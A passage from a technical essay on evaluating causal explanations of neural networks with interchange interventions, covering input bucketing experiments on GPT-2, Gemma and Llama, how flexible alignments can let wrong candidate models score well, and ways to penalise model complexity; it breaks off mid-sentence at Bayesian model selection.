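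If this is right, even an ideal intervention at that token could score at most 87.5% (own arithmetic), because the copied state contains no information about the source's o1 and o2. A better search would then not have found the answer there, and the score of 0.78 would not mean that the network had completed 78% of the calculation.

### Which inputs can replace each other

To find out where a middling score comes from, Li and colleagues draw an interchangeability graph, which connects two inputs only if swaps between them succeed in both directions. A clique is a group of inputs that are all connected to each other. Geiger and colleagues looked for such groups in 2021.

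Finding the largest clique in a big graph takes too long, and stray failures would break up the clique, so Li and colleagues search greedily for near-cliques, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.

1. The search starts from one of the ten inputs with the most connections.
2. It adds the input that keeps the group most densely connected, and continues until any addition would bring the density below 98%.
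3. It does the same from the other nine starting points, and keeps the largest group as a bucket.
4. It removes that bucket and looks for another among the remaining inputs. Whatever is left at the end forms the last bucket.

For o5 at position 77, the search produced two buckets. In one, "o1 and o2" was nearly always false, and in the other it was true. Swaps within each bucket had a high IIA, and swaps between the buckets had a low one. A site that held only o3 would produce the same pattern (own arithmetic):

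| Value of "o1 and o2" | Share of swaps | IIA for o5 |
|---|---|---|
| False in base and source | 56.25% | 100% |
| True in base and source | 6.25% | 100% |
| Different in base and source | 37.5% | 50% |

When the conjunction is false, the answer equals o3, so a site for o3 behaves exactly like a site for the answer. The coarse model therefore lacked the variable that distinguishes the buckets. Li and colleagues added this variable to the candidate model as o4, splitting the output into o4 and o3.

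The bucket with a false conjunction is the better evidence because it contains both answers, so a site with no effect would score only 50%. In the other bucket the answer is always "true", so every swap succeeds even if the site has no effect.

Li and colleagues then trained two classifiers to predict an input's bucket, one from the truth values of o1, o2 and o3, and the other from the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal state as a small number of active features from a large learned set. Both classifiers worked on inputs that the search had not grouped, and they largely agreed. This reduces the selection problem from the previous section, because a group of swaps that had succeeded by chance would give the classifiers no rule to learn.

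The classifiers don't guarantee that a bucket corresponds to one value of a hidden variable. *Input swap graphs*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes a related method that connects two inputs when a swap leaves the output unchanged, so it needs no candidate model. One of its counterexamples is a program that adds two numbers and outputs only whether the sum is odd or even. The method connects inputs with sums of 2 and 4, even though the stored sums differ. The post recommends measuring a rich output, such as the full probability distribution over next words, to make such coincidences less likely.

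The logic task has only two answers and can have the same problem. At a site that holds o3, all inputs with o3 true also form a clique, although the conjunction is true for some of them and false for others. This clique contains half of the inputs, while the clique of inputs with a false conjunction contains three quarters, so a search for the largest clique should find the informative one. If o3 were true 90% of the time, the uninformative clique would be larger (own arithmetic).

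### From the answer to its ingredients

Li and colleagues next applied the procedure to o4. DAS found a nearly perfect site at position 81, which by the same token count is the equals sign after the last symbol, and a weaker one at position 78 in layer 5, which would be t4. When they grouped the inputs by swaps at the weaker site, o1 was false throughout the main bucket. They concluded that o4 should be split into o1 and o2. In the completed hierarchy, o1 and o2 determine o4, and o4 and o3 determine the answer.

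The split again follows the order in which GPT-2 reads the symbols. At t4 it can already compare t2 with t4, but o2 also requires t5.

The main bucket is weak evidence for this second split. If o1 is false, o4 is false too, so swapping o4 between two such inputs should never change the answer, and a site with no effect would pass. The overall score is not much more informative, since a site that held only o1 would score 87.5% on o4 and one with no effect would score 81.25% (own arithmetic). A direct search for o1 gives better evidence, as it found o1 at the same position and layer.

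Li and colleagues also conclude from the recovered hierarchy that GPT-2 uses the intended formula. GPT-2's outputs alone can't show this, because the formula (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3) gives the same answers as the intended one on every input.

A single swap shows why a site for o4 supports this conclusion. Suppose all three facts are false in the base, and only o3 is true in the source. The conjunction of o1 and o2 is false in both, so copying o4 should leave the answer false. A network using the other formula would compute "o1 or o3" and "o2 or o3". Both are true in the source, so copying them would change the base's answer to true. Both would also be true if o1 and o2 were true and o3 were false, so the conjunction can't be determined from these two values alone. A nearly perfect score for o4 is therefore hard to explain if the network passes on only these two values.

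The conclusion would be firmer if Li and colleagues had also tested the rival formula by swapping its own variables. They report searches for o1, o2, o3 and o4, but not for "o1 or o3" or "o2 or o3".

### Positions in a list

Li and colleagues also tested whether bucketing works on pretrained language models. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", then asked who had filled a particular container. The candidate model has one variable, which is the list position of the statement the question refers to. Its output mechanism returns the name at that position.

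The intervention replaces the entire state of the prompt's last token at layer 15. If the source's question is about its second statement and the base's question is about its seventh, the candidate model predicts that Gemma will name the person in the base's second statement.

Li and colleagues tested every pair among 512 prompts that Gemma had answered correctly. Swaps succeeded in both directions for 24% of pairs. Even an intervention with no effect would succeed for about 10%, because both prompts concern the same position in one pair in ten (own calculation, assuming all positions are equally common). The result is therefore some evidence for a position variable, but the candidate model fails on most pairs.

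Most successes were at the edges of the list. The main bucket held mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the other bucket held mostly questions about the six in between. A classifier that used only the position learned the same boundary. On the inputs it assigned to the main bucket, the IIA was 90%, and 81% of pairs were connected. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features reached an IIA of 98%, with 97% of pairs connected.

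These scores are much more informative than the overall density. An intervention with no effect would succeed on only about a quarter of swaps among the four edge positions (own arithmetic), so Gemma seems to use position there. Li and colleagues take the second classifier's higher scores as a sign that Gemma itself represents the boundary. But a stricter rule can raise the IIA by admitting fewer inputs, so the two classifiers can be compared fairly only if their buckets are similar in size.

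*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) had already found the failure in the middle of the list by measuring each position separately. With 20 groups of items, position explained only about 20% of Gemma's answers in the middle, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups. The paper identified two other mechanisms that help the model find the right item. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to locate its group, and the reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer's own token.

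The pointer is necessary because Gemma, like GPT-2, processes "John" without access to the later word "cup", so the state at "John" can't record what he filled. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Gemma relies mainly on the pointer when the requested item comes first in its group. The names come first in Li and colleagues' prompts, so the pointer is probably the main variable missing from their position model.

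A pointer to the answer is easy to confuse with the answer itself, and if the state held the answer itself, the candidate model would again be trivial. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used sources whose answer did not appear in the base. Copying the state at the layer where they had located the pointer did not make Gemma give that answer, presumably because the base contained nothing for the pointer to point to. Copying the state one layer later did, because by then the model had retrieved the word.

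They also compared candidate models by how closely each predicted Gemma's probabilities for the possible answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A variable that selects exactly one position averaged 0.44, worse than treating all positions as equally likely (0.50). A model combining all three mechanisms averaged 0.95.

Adding two variables accounts for only about 40% of this gain. The rest comes from a change to the position variable, which the coarse model already had. The combined model spreads it over neighbouring positions, and that change alone raises the average to 0.76 (averaged here from three published scores).

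Bucketing was less informative here than in the logic task. It showed that the position model fails in the middle of the list, but it didn't reveal a missing variable, as it had with "o1 and o2". Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified the missing mechanisms by constructing pairs of prompts on which position, word and pointer each predicted a different answer.

### Languages of cities

The third experiment concerns facts that a model learned in training. It uses the *RAVEL* benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether a researcher can change one attribute of a city, such as its continent, without changing others, such as its language. The Cause score measures how often a swap transfers the intended attribute, and the Iso score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. Multi-task DAS (MDAS) trains a site so that a swap does both.

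All five methods trained with labels had difficulty separating country from language, one of the hardest pairs in Llama2-7B. The benchmark's main score is the average of Cause and Iso, so an intervention that does nothing scores about 50% (own arithmetic), from close to 100% on Iso and close to zero on Cause. MDAS, the best method, scored 60.1% on entities it had not seen in training.

Li and colleagues used MDAS to find a site for language in Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the city's name. On held-out data the IIA was 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were connected in the graph. The search found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a bucket with a very low score.

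Li and colleagues conclude that the site has collapsed the languages into a few coarse groups. If so, the network has merged values in its representation at that site, whereas in the refund example the researcher merged values in the candidate model. Unlike the refund merge, merging languages is not permissible, because the model has to name the right language.

The 98% scores are not evidence that the site carries language. The candidate model predicts that a swap between two English-speaking cities will leave the answer as "English", so an intervention with no effect would score 100% in that bucket. It would also produce a bucket for each language, starting with the most common ones.

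The separation between English and Spanish supports the same conclusion. If the site held distinct states for the two languages, copying the state from a prompt about Madrid into a prompt about London should change the answer to "Spanish". Swaps would succeed in both directions, and the cities would belong in one bucket. Too many of these swaps failed, so the cities ended up in separate buckets. The merge therefore seems nearly complete, with the site making little difference to which language Llama names.

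The swaps may have some effect. If they had none, a swap would succeed in one direction whenever it succeeded in the other, so the IIA would equal the share of connected pairs. The reported IIA is about four points higher, which suggests that some swaps worked in only one direction, if both figures describe comparable pairs. A researcher could settle the question by recording Llama's answer after each failed swap. If Llama nearly always names the base city's language, the site has almost no effect, but if it often names a third language, the site carries coarse information.

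MDAS may have caused the collapse. Its training rewards the site for leaving a city's other attributes unchanged, and language is closely tied to country, so a site with little effect can satisfy much of the objective. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that MDAS isolated language only by losing most of the information about it.

### Candidate models with several variables

The method has worked best on candidate models with only one variable to test, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation. They expect large buckets to be harder to find when variables interact and their errors accumulate.

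Requiring every variable to pass adds to this difficulty, so splitting a variable may shrink a bucket even if the finer candidate model is correct.

Li and colleagues also point out that the researcher must choose the task and an initial candidate model beforehand. The choice of inputs matters just as much, because buckets can reveal only differences among the inputs tested. If every request in a test of the refund policy concerned an unopened item, we couldn't tell from any bucket that the candidate model omitted the packaging clause.

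## When a flexible alignment lets the wrong model pass

IIA scores a candidate model together with an alignment. In most of the experiments so far, a search fitted that alignment to the candidate model's own predictions. If the search has enough freedom, a wrong model can score well. Splitting a variable or widening its site can add freedom, so a finer model might score higher than a coarser one for this reason alone.

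Wu and colleagues checked for this in the Alpaca study by running their search on a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which answered almost none of the price prompts correctly. Alignments in its first layer scored between 0% and 69%, depending on the token, while always giving the most frequent answer scored 66%. At the high-scoring tokens, the search had found directions that push the network towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the two. The search could also find directions that push the network towards "dog" and "give". The alignment failed every transfer test and scored 0% on a LLaMA-7B with different random weights.

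An intervention that changes nothing would score close to 0% on the random network. With that as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, the best alignment would get a rescaled score of 0.69, although it carries almost no information about prices. With the dummy's 66% as the floor, it would get 0.09 (my calculation). The floor for a fitted alignment should therefore be the accuracy a search can reach when there is nothing to find.

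### How much freedom a rotation has

A swap depends only on which subspace serves as the site, and choosing k dimensions out of d takes k(d − k) independent numbers. A second site of the same size has to come from the remaining dimensions, which adds k(d − 2k), and so on. In a state with 4,096 dimensions, like Alpaca's, the totals are (own arithmetic):

| Sites | Independent numbers to fit |
|---|---|
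| One site of 300 dimensions | 1.14 million |
| Three sites of 300 dimensions each | 3.15 million |
| Three sites of 100 dimensions each | 1.17 million |

Splitting the check variable into clause variables nearly triples the freedom of the search if each clause variable gets as many dimensions as the check variable had. Dividing the original dimensions among the clause variables instead increases that freedom by less than 3%.

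More freedom doesn't guarantee a higher score, because a model with more variables also has more kinds of swap to pass. In the BERT experiment, the two-variable model had 50% more freedom than the one-variable model but never scored higher. In the 16-neuron equality network, the searches for both models divided the layer in half and so had the same freedom. A difference in freedom therefore can't explain why the two-variable model scored higher in the first layer.

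### Any model fits if the alignment can be any function

These counts apply to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment to be one. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment can be any invertible function, every candidate model that solves the task passes every interchange intervention on every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
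- Every layer keeps all inputs distinct, so that no two inputs produce the same hidden state.
- From every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the candidate model's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

In the refund policy example, suppose the verdict network has a wider hidden layer in which each of the eight kinds of request leaves a slightly different trace. The network doesn't use these traces and approves whenever its verdict neuron is above 0.5. An unrestricted alignment can map the hidden state to three sites, each holding a code for the whole request. The codes can form 8³ = 512 combinations, but ordinary requests produce only the eight in which all three codes agree.

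Swapping clause A puts the source's code next to two of the base's codes. If base and source are different kinds of request, the network never produces this combination on its own, so the alignment can map it back to any hidden state. It can read A from the first code and B and C from the others, then output a state with the verdict neuron on if all three hold. The three-variable model then scores 100%, even though the alignment combines the separate clause values and the network never does. This construction is my own and follows the method of the proof.

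The theorem guarantees that such an alignment exists, but a search may not find it. When Sutter and colleagues searched for a non-linear alignment for the identity of the first object in the equality task, accuracy on the training data exceeded 99% with 1,000 examples but stayed below 55% with 1.28 million. A lookup table of this kind becomes harder to fit as the number of examples grows.

### Networks that can't do the task

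Sutter and colleagues then compared three kinds of alignment: single neurons, rotations of the kind DAS learns, and reversible neural networks, which can represent non-linear functions. In an untrained equality network, the most complex reversible network gave the model with both relations an interchange intervention accuracy of more than 80%. An intervention with no effect would score about 50%.

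They obtained a more extreme result with Pythia, a family of language models. In the task, the language model must name the person who receives something. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The candidate model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Of the four Pythia sizes tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. But with a non-linear alignment, the candidate model scored 100% on all four sizes when their weights were random.

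A network that can't do the task can still pass. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because its last assumption fails. Without a swap, the alignment translates the state and then translates it straight back, so the network gives its usual wrong answer. After a swap, the alignment can translate the mixture into a state that leads to the right answer. IIA on pairs of different inputs measures only the answers after a swap.

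The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network gave an IIA near 100% at every checkpoint, so its score can't be used to tell when the model learned the task. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this suggests linear encoding, but that they can't formally justify the inference. They also observe that a rotation sometimes scores above the model's accuracy, so the rotation may also have learned part of the task.

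Testing on new inputs exposed the problem with the fitted alignment in only one of these two experiments. The main Pythia test used new sentences with familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that had not been used in the search, the non-linear alignment failed on the random network. On the trained network it still scored 100%, and rotations remained reasonably high. In the equality task, the objects are lists of random numbers, so the test inputs were already new, but the untrained network still passed more than 80% of the swaps. Here the alignment had apparently learned to compare objects itself, a skill that carries over to new objects.

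### Two formulas on networks trained to use one of them

A wrong model is easiest to recognise when the researcher has built the network. Sutter and colleagues built one for a task with three comparisons, E1, E2 and E3, each of which is true if two objects match. The answer is true when (E1 and E2) or (E2 and E3), which is equivalent to E2 and (E1 or E3). The first formula gives a candidate model with a variable for each bracketed conjunction. The second gives a model with one variable for E2 and another for "E1 or E3". Both models give the correct output for every ordinary input.

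They trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second, with the training method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. They then tested both candidate models on both networks. These are the approximate IIAs at the second layer:

| Network and alignment | Two conjunctions | E2 and "E1 or E3" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on two conjunctions, rotation | 100% | 75% |
| Trained on E2 and "E1 or E3", rotation | 65% | 100% |
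| Either network, non-linear alignment | Near 100% | Near 100% |

The right model scored higher on both networks with rotations, but this difference disappeared with the non-linear alignment. On networks that had learned the task without being pushed towards either formula, the second model scored higher with rotations in the later layers, but both models scored almost perfectly with the non-linear alignment.

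To match the second model on some swaps, the non-linear alignment has to recover E2 from traces that the first network was not using. For example, suppose only E1 is true in the base and only E2 is true in the source. The second model predicts that copying E2 will make the answer true, since "E1 or E3" already holds in the base. But both conjunctions are false in both inputs, so a site that holds only the conjunctions has the same content in each, and no swap inside it can change the answer.

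Sutter and colleagues balanced their swaps so that half should change the answer. Swaps that had no effect would therefore score 50%. With rotations, the wrong models scored 75% and 65%, or 0.5 and 0.3 when rescaled so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1 (own arithmetic). So a false candidate model can get a partial score of this size on a network that solves the task perfectly, even when the alignment is linear.

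### Dormant pathways

Researchers disagree about whether rotations can also make a wrong model pass outright. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can have the predicted effect through a subspace that the network doesn't use. Such a subspace combines a disconnected direction, whose value differs between base and source but doesn't affect later computations, with a dormant direction, whose value could change the output but is the same on both inputs. Swapping along a direction halfway between the two turns the difference in the disconnected direction into a change in the dormant one.

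Their toy network has three hidden neurons and outputs its own input x. The first neuron holds x, but the output ignores it. The second is always 0 and the third holds x, and the output is twice the second plus the third. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, a swap along the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's value. This works for every pair, so the direction scores 100% (own arithmetic), even though the output ignores the first neuron and the second never varies without an intervention.

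Makelov and colleagues expect such subspaces to be common in MLP layers, the parts of a language model that process each token separately, because the weights that follow an MLP's hidden state ignore many of its directions. Using DAS, they found one in GPT-2 that seemed to encode the order of two names, but earlier work had found that its layer contributes little to the task. They don't reject subspace swaps in general. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the main state that each layer reads and adds to, and confirmed its role with further experiments.

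In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the test for such illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and repeats the swap with the rest. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. In the toy network, the third neuron alone is the obvious faithful site. After the removal, a swap there raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so this site fails the test.

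By our arithmetic, the suspicious direction does better on this test, reaching 2.6. The reply reports that Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remaining part to unit length in practice, and predicts that this would make the third neuron look even worse. In fact, both swaps then produce the full 5. Neither version of the test separates the two directions. A simpler check that does separate them in this network is to repeat the swap while holding the second neuron at 0, its value on every ordinary input. The suspicious direction then has no effect, while the third neuron still gives 5. To use this check in a real network, a researcher would first have to find the directions along which ordinary inputs barely vary.

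In their reply, Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They report that the MLP directions had an IIA between 0.0% and 4.2%, while task accuracy was 91.6%. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the change in the gap between the two names' scores, which a swap can narrow without changing which name scores higher. These GPT-2 results are therefore not an example of a dormant pathway having a perfect IIA, although the toy network proves that one can.

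### Several explanations of one network

Wu and colleagues prefer to treat these cases as facts about distributed representations. They compare the toy network to the calculation x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways, so more than one description is correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that many algorithms can align with the same network, a finding that Sutter and colleagues cite.

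Some of this multiplicity is harmless. On the clause network for the refund policy, 14 candidate models score 100% with the right sites (own count). They differ in which clauses have variables and which of those clauses share one, but 13 of them are simplifications of the model with three clause variables. In the three-comparison task, however, neither formula is a simplification of the other, so if both score 100%, at least one of the scores reflects the alignment more than the computation the researcher trained into the network.

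The score also leaves much of a candidate model's structure undetermined, because it depends only on the model's answer under an intervention, not on its mechanisms or graph. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* starts from this observation and introduces a method that doesn't need a full candidate model. The researcher specifies only the possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce. On *MIB*, the method performed about as well as supervised alignment with the same data and training budget. It uses only linear alignments because of Sutter and colleagues' result.

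Suppose a researcher splits a variable in a model of the refund policy. The original model combines all three clauses at once, and the new one first combines "recent" and "unopened" and then adds the price. If the researcher swaps only the clause variables, both models predict the same answer on every swap, so they get the same score. Evidence for the extra variable can come only from swaps at its own site.

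### Fair tests of merged and split variables

To compare a check variable with three clause variables, a researcher should use the same kind of alignment for both and keep the total size of the sites the same. If the check variable has 300 dimensions, each clause variable gets 100. This nearly equalises the freedom of the two searches, but the finer model would fail if a clause needed more than 100 dimensions. Repeating the comparison at several total sizes would show whether the ranking depends on that choice. With non-linear alignments, equal site sizes do little to stop the wrong model from passing, because the capacity of the alignment can itself raise IIA. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA rose with both the size of the site and the size of the reversible network.

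Test inputs should differ from fitting inputs in content as well as wording, as the unseen names did for Pythia. For the refund policy, that means new products, prices and dates. There are only eight combinations of clause values, so the search will cover all of them, but the researcher can hold back some pairings of base and source. Good candidates are the decisive pairs from the decomposition test, in which the base fails only clause A and the source satisfies A but fails another clause. A lookup table need not give the right answer on pairings left out of the search, but separate clause sites should.

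Because an alignment can also learn a rule that generalises, each candidate model needs a control network that doesn't implement that model. A network with random weights is the easiest control to make, but its score may be too low a baseline. The clause values may be hard to isolate with a rotation in an untrained network, whereas a trained network organises its states around the task, which can raise a false model's score, as in the three-comparison task. A stricter control for the clause model is a network of the same design trained to store only the verdict. If the clause model scores 75% on that control and 80% on the network under study, only the five-point difference is evidence for the model.

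The verdict network can't serve as a control for the check-variable model, because the model is true of that network. A network with three clause sites doesn't work either, since passing with three variables implies passing with one. The check-variable model needs a control that doesn't apply the policy at all, such as a network trained on different clauses. Even then, the model may pass if the site is wide enough to carry the whole input, because a flexible alignment can compute the verdict itself.

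## Weighing fit against the number of variables

Even with matched alignments and controls, a check variable and three clause variables are tested on different swaps. The check variable predicts the result of one kind of swap, in which the whole check comes from the source. The clause variables predict the results of seven kinds, one for each non-empty subset of the clauses. Statistical methods for weighing fit against complexity compare how well two models predict the same data, so they don't apply directly to IIA scores, which usually come from different swaps for each model.

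Testing can become meaningless if the model being tested determines which tests count. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, and she predicts what will happen to both if Omar sets B to 5. Omar does so and gets a different result. Sofia replies that he must have changed A as well, so his experiment doesn't count. She accepts an experiment only when its result matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under a rule like hers, no experiment can refute any causal model that fits the observations made without intervening. A researcher who wants to compare candidate models should therefore fix the list of swaps before testing them.

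### A common test set

In a shared test set, each test specifies a base input, a source input and the part of the network to copy. Every candidate model must predict the network's answer on every test. If a model has no variable for the copied part, it uses a default prediction that the researcher states in advance, such as "the answer stays the same".

Each test on the clause network from the refund example copies the sites of one, two or three clauses from a single source. The table gives the scores when all seven kinds of swap are equally common and anything without its own variable keeps its base value. I calculated all the figures for the refund policy in this section.

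| Candidate model | Variables | IIA on the common test set |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 0 | 83.5% |
| Check variable | 1 | 86.6% |
| Clause A only | 1 | 87.5% |
| Clauses A and B | 2 | 92.9% |
| "Recent and unopened", and price | 2 | 92.9% |
| Clauses A, B and C | 3 | 100% |

The check variable scores 100% on its own tests, which replace all three sites together. On the other six kinds of test, it can give only the default prediction, and its overall score is lower than that of a model with a variable for clause A alone.

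The ranking reverses on the verdict network. If we align clause A with the verdict neuron and the other two clauses with neurons that have no effect, the three-clause model scores 87.5%, the same as always predicting "no change". The check-variable model scores 100%. The common test set therefore ranks the right model higher on each network, which separate test sets are not guaranteed to do.

We also need to state the mix of swaps, because it affects the result. Asiaee swaps each internal unit with a fixed probability. With the three clause sites and a probability of 0.5, all seven kinds of swap would be equally common. With a probability of 0.1, fewer than 0.4% of the swaps that replace any site would replace all three, so we could rarely use the check variable to make a prediction.

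In Asiaee's experiments, the gap between two methods of compressing a network that recognises handwritten digits depended on the swap probability. One method merges neurons using learned linear maps, and the other removes the neurons that vary least. When both kept 128 of 512 neurons, merging scored 95.6% and removal scored 91.7% at a swap probability of 0.1. At 0.5, they scored 48.3% and 49.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

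The test set also limits how fine a model the researcher can justify. *Coarsening Causal DAG Models* (Madaleno, Misra and Markham, 2026) describes a method that merges variables that respond to exactly the same interventions. In one example, variables 1 and 2 both cause variable 3, which causes variable 4. If the researcher can intervene only on 1 and 2, the method merges 3 and 4. Similarly, if every test replaced all three clause values with those from one source, the results could not distinguish a model with three clause variables from one with a single check variable.

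### Comparing two models swap by swap

A common test set lets the researcher compare two models on the same base, source and intervention each time. Asiaee recommends analysing the difference between the paired scores, which often varies much less than two separate estimates.

Suppose we run 1,000 single-clause swaps on an imperfect network, and the three-clause model predicts 95% of the answers correctly. The check-variable model makes no prediction about these swaps, so we use "refuse" as its default, which is right 87.5% of the time. If the three-clause model predicts "approve" 125 times, as expected, the two models disagree on exactly those swaps. Given these accuracies, the three-clause model must be right on 100 of them and the default on the other 25. The three-clause model therefore leads by 7.5 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.1 points.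 If we had tested each model on a separate sample of 1,000 swaps, the interval would have been plus or minus 2.5 points.

This interval is valid only if the researcher chose the number of swaps in advance. If they check the results after every hundred swaps and stop when one model is ahead, leads that arise by chance will look significant too often. Asiaee solves this with confidence sequences, which give an interval after every swap. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true value, so the researcher may stop or continue at any time.

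The simplest version divides the permitted 5% risk of error among all possible sample sizes. The share for n swaps is

$$\delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

with δ = 0.05, and the shares add up to δ. After 1,000 swaps, the margin for a single IIA is 9.5 points, compared with 4.3 for Asiaee's interval with a fixed sample size. A paired difference ranges from −1 to 1, which doubles both margins. Neither would confirm the 7.5-point lead, and the confidence sequence would need about 7,900 swaps to do so.

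The margins are this wide because they don't account for how much the scores actually vary. In Asiaee's second version, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money for each possible value of the true mean and bets against that value on every observation. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the interval excludes every value against which the gambler has reached 20.

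For one compressed network, confirming an IIA of at least 95% took 9,849 swaps with the simple method and 342 with the betting method. In a paired comparison, two compression methods differed by 3.3 points. The margin of error was 6.7 points with the simple method and 1.6 with the betting method, so the difference was distinguishable from zero only with the betting method.

A researcher who tests many candidate models and reports the best one also needs wider intervals. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the 5% risk by the number of models. For the 14 candidate models that fit the clause network, this widens the fixed-sample margin at 1,000 swaps from 4.3 to 5.6 points. Ten clauses would allow 678,569 ways to leave clauses out or let them share variables, but the margin would be only 9.3 points. Fitting an alignment for each model would be a much bigger obstacle than the wider margin.

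### Fit against variable count

Confidence intervals can show that a finer model predicts better, but not whether the gain justifies the extra variables. One option is to report the best score for each number of variables and let the reader decide. On the clause network, the best scores are 83.5%, 87.5%, 92.9% and 100% for zero, one, two and three variables. The check-variable model is not among these best models because another one-variable model scores higher.

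The trade-off between strength and IIA that Pîslar and colleagues report is another frontier, but strength counts explained inputs rather than variables.

Counting variables can mislead because a single variable can have any number of values. A variable that records all eight combinations of clause values counts as one, and so does the pair of price limits in the Alpaca experiment, which has roughly 250,000 values. We could count values instead, in which case the check variable has two and the three clause variables have six in total. But this count leaves out the mechanisms. Both models need the same rule for combining the clauses, which the check-variable model applies before its variable and the three-clause model applies after its variables.

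### Information criteria

A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no published version of IIA with a complexity penalty. General model selection methods can still show what such a penalty would do.

They require errors and complexity to be in the same unit, such as bits. Suppose a recipient knows a candidate model's predictions and we want to send them the network's actual answers. We need to send only the corrections. If the model is right with probability a, the best code takes on average

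$$H(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits per swap. For 1,000 single-clause swaps, the corrections take about 286 bits at 95% accuracy and 544 bits at 87.5%. The three-clause model therefore saves 257 bits compared with the constant "refuse".

A better default would reduce this saving. The clause network approves after half of the single-clause swaps if it approved the base, and after one in 14 if it did not. A default that used these probabilities would need 450 bits, cutting the saving to about 163 bits. The researcher therefore has to choose the default as carefully as the candidate models.

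The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalize each parameter fitted to the data. In bits, the penalty per parameter is 1.44 for AIC and half the base-2 logarithm of the sample size for BIC. With 1,000 swaps, the BIC penalty is about 5 bits per parameter.

Suppose each variable has a one-dimensional site in a layer with 768 dimensions. The three-clause model has two more sites than the check-variable model, and DAS fits 766 numbers for one and 765 for the other. The BIC penalty for these 1,531 numbers is about 7,600 bits, nearly 30 times what the three-clause model saves. The saving grows in proportion to the number of swaps, while the penalty grows much more slowly, so the three-clause model scores better beyond about 46,000 swaps. Under AIC, the penalty is about 2,200 bits, and the three-clause model scores better beyond about 8,600 swaps.

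At 1,000 swaps, BIC would reject the three-clause model even if it made no errors. The constant "refuse" needs only 544 bits of corrections, so no finer model could save more than that. BIC would favor a perfect three-clause model only with about 20,000 swaps or more.

BIC was designed for samples that are large compared with the number of fitted parameters, and here there are more parameters than swaps. BIC also assumes that the swaps are independent, but the refund policy allows only 192 combinations of base, source and swapped clause, so 46,000 swaps would repeat each combination about 240 times, apart from differences in wording.

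Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024) warn in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* that the number of parameters in a model depends on how the researcher writes the model down, and that this problem is worse for models with more parameters than they need. For example, a researcher who used single neurons as sites would have no directions to fit.

### Description length

Two-part description length replaces the parameter count with the length of an actual description. The total is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to correct its predictions. The result depends on what the statement of the model includes:

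| What the researcher counts | Extra bits for three clause variables | Swaps before they win |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the candidate models' truth tables | 4 | 16 |
| The choice of a single neuron for each site | 19 | 75 |
| Learned directions, as in AIC | 2,200 | 8,600 |
| Learned directions, as in BIC | 11,900 (at the break-even point) | 46,000 |

The candidate models themselves are almost equally long. With every truth table written out, the check-variable model has 10 entries and the three-clause model has 14. Nearly all of the difference in the last two rows comes from describing where the variables are in the network.

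A flexible alignment can perform computation that the candidate model should account for, as in the verdict network with slightly different traces for each request. Although a reader can understand the procedure without seeing 1,531 coordinates, which is a reason to leave the alignment out of the count, counting only the candidate model misses this computation.

The closest published work to a complexity-adjusted IIA is *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026). They divide the description length of a network's behaviour into the complexity of the explanation and the information needed to correct it. They then set a minimum level of faithfulness and choose the simplest explanation that reaches it, rather than minimising the sum of the two parts. They can do this because an interpretability researcher, unlike a scientist with noisy data,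 has the complete network.

On our common test set, we would select a model with one variable if we required at least 85% accuracy, a model with two variables at 90%, and the three-clause model at 95%. This rule doesn't require us to decide how many errors an extra variable is worth, but the threshold determines which model we select.

Gauderis and colleagues also acknowledge that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. A clerk who already knows the refund policy needs almost no extra description to understand three clause variables.

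*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) searches for short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input. Researchers want a short description of the computation itself, so the paper treats the length of the parameter description as only a proxy. A similar problem arises with IIA, because an alignment that takes many numbers to specify may pick out a simple computation.

### Bayesian model selection

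Bayesian model selection penalises complexity without counting parameters. The marginal likelihood of a model M is the probability it gives to the data D, averaged over all its possible settings θ:

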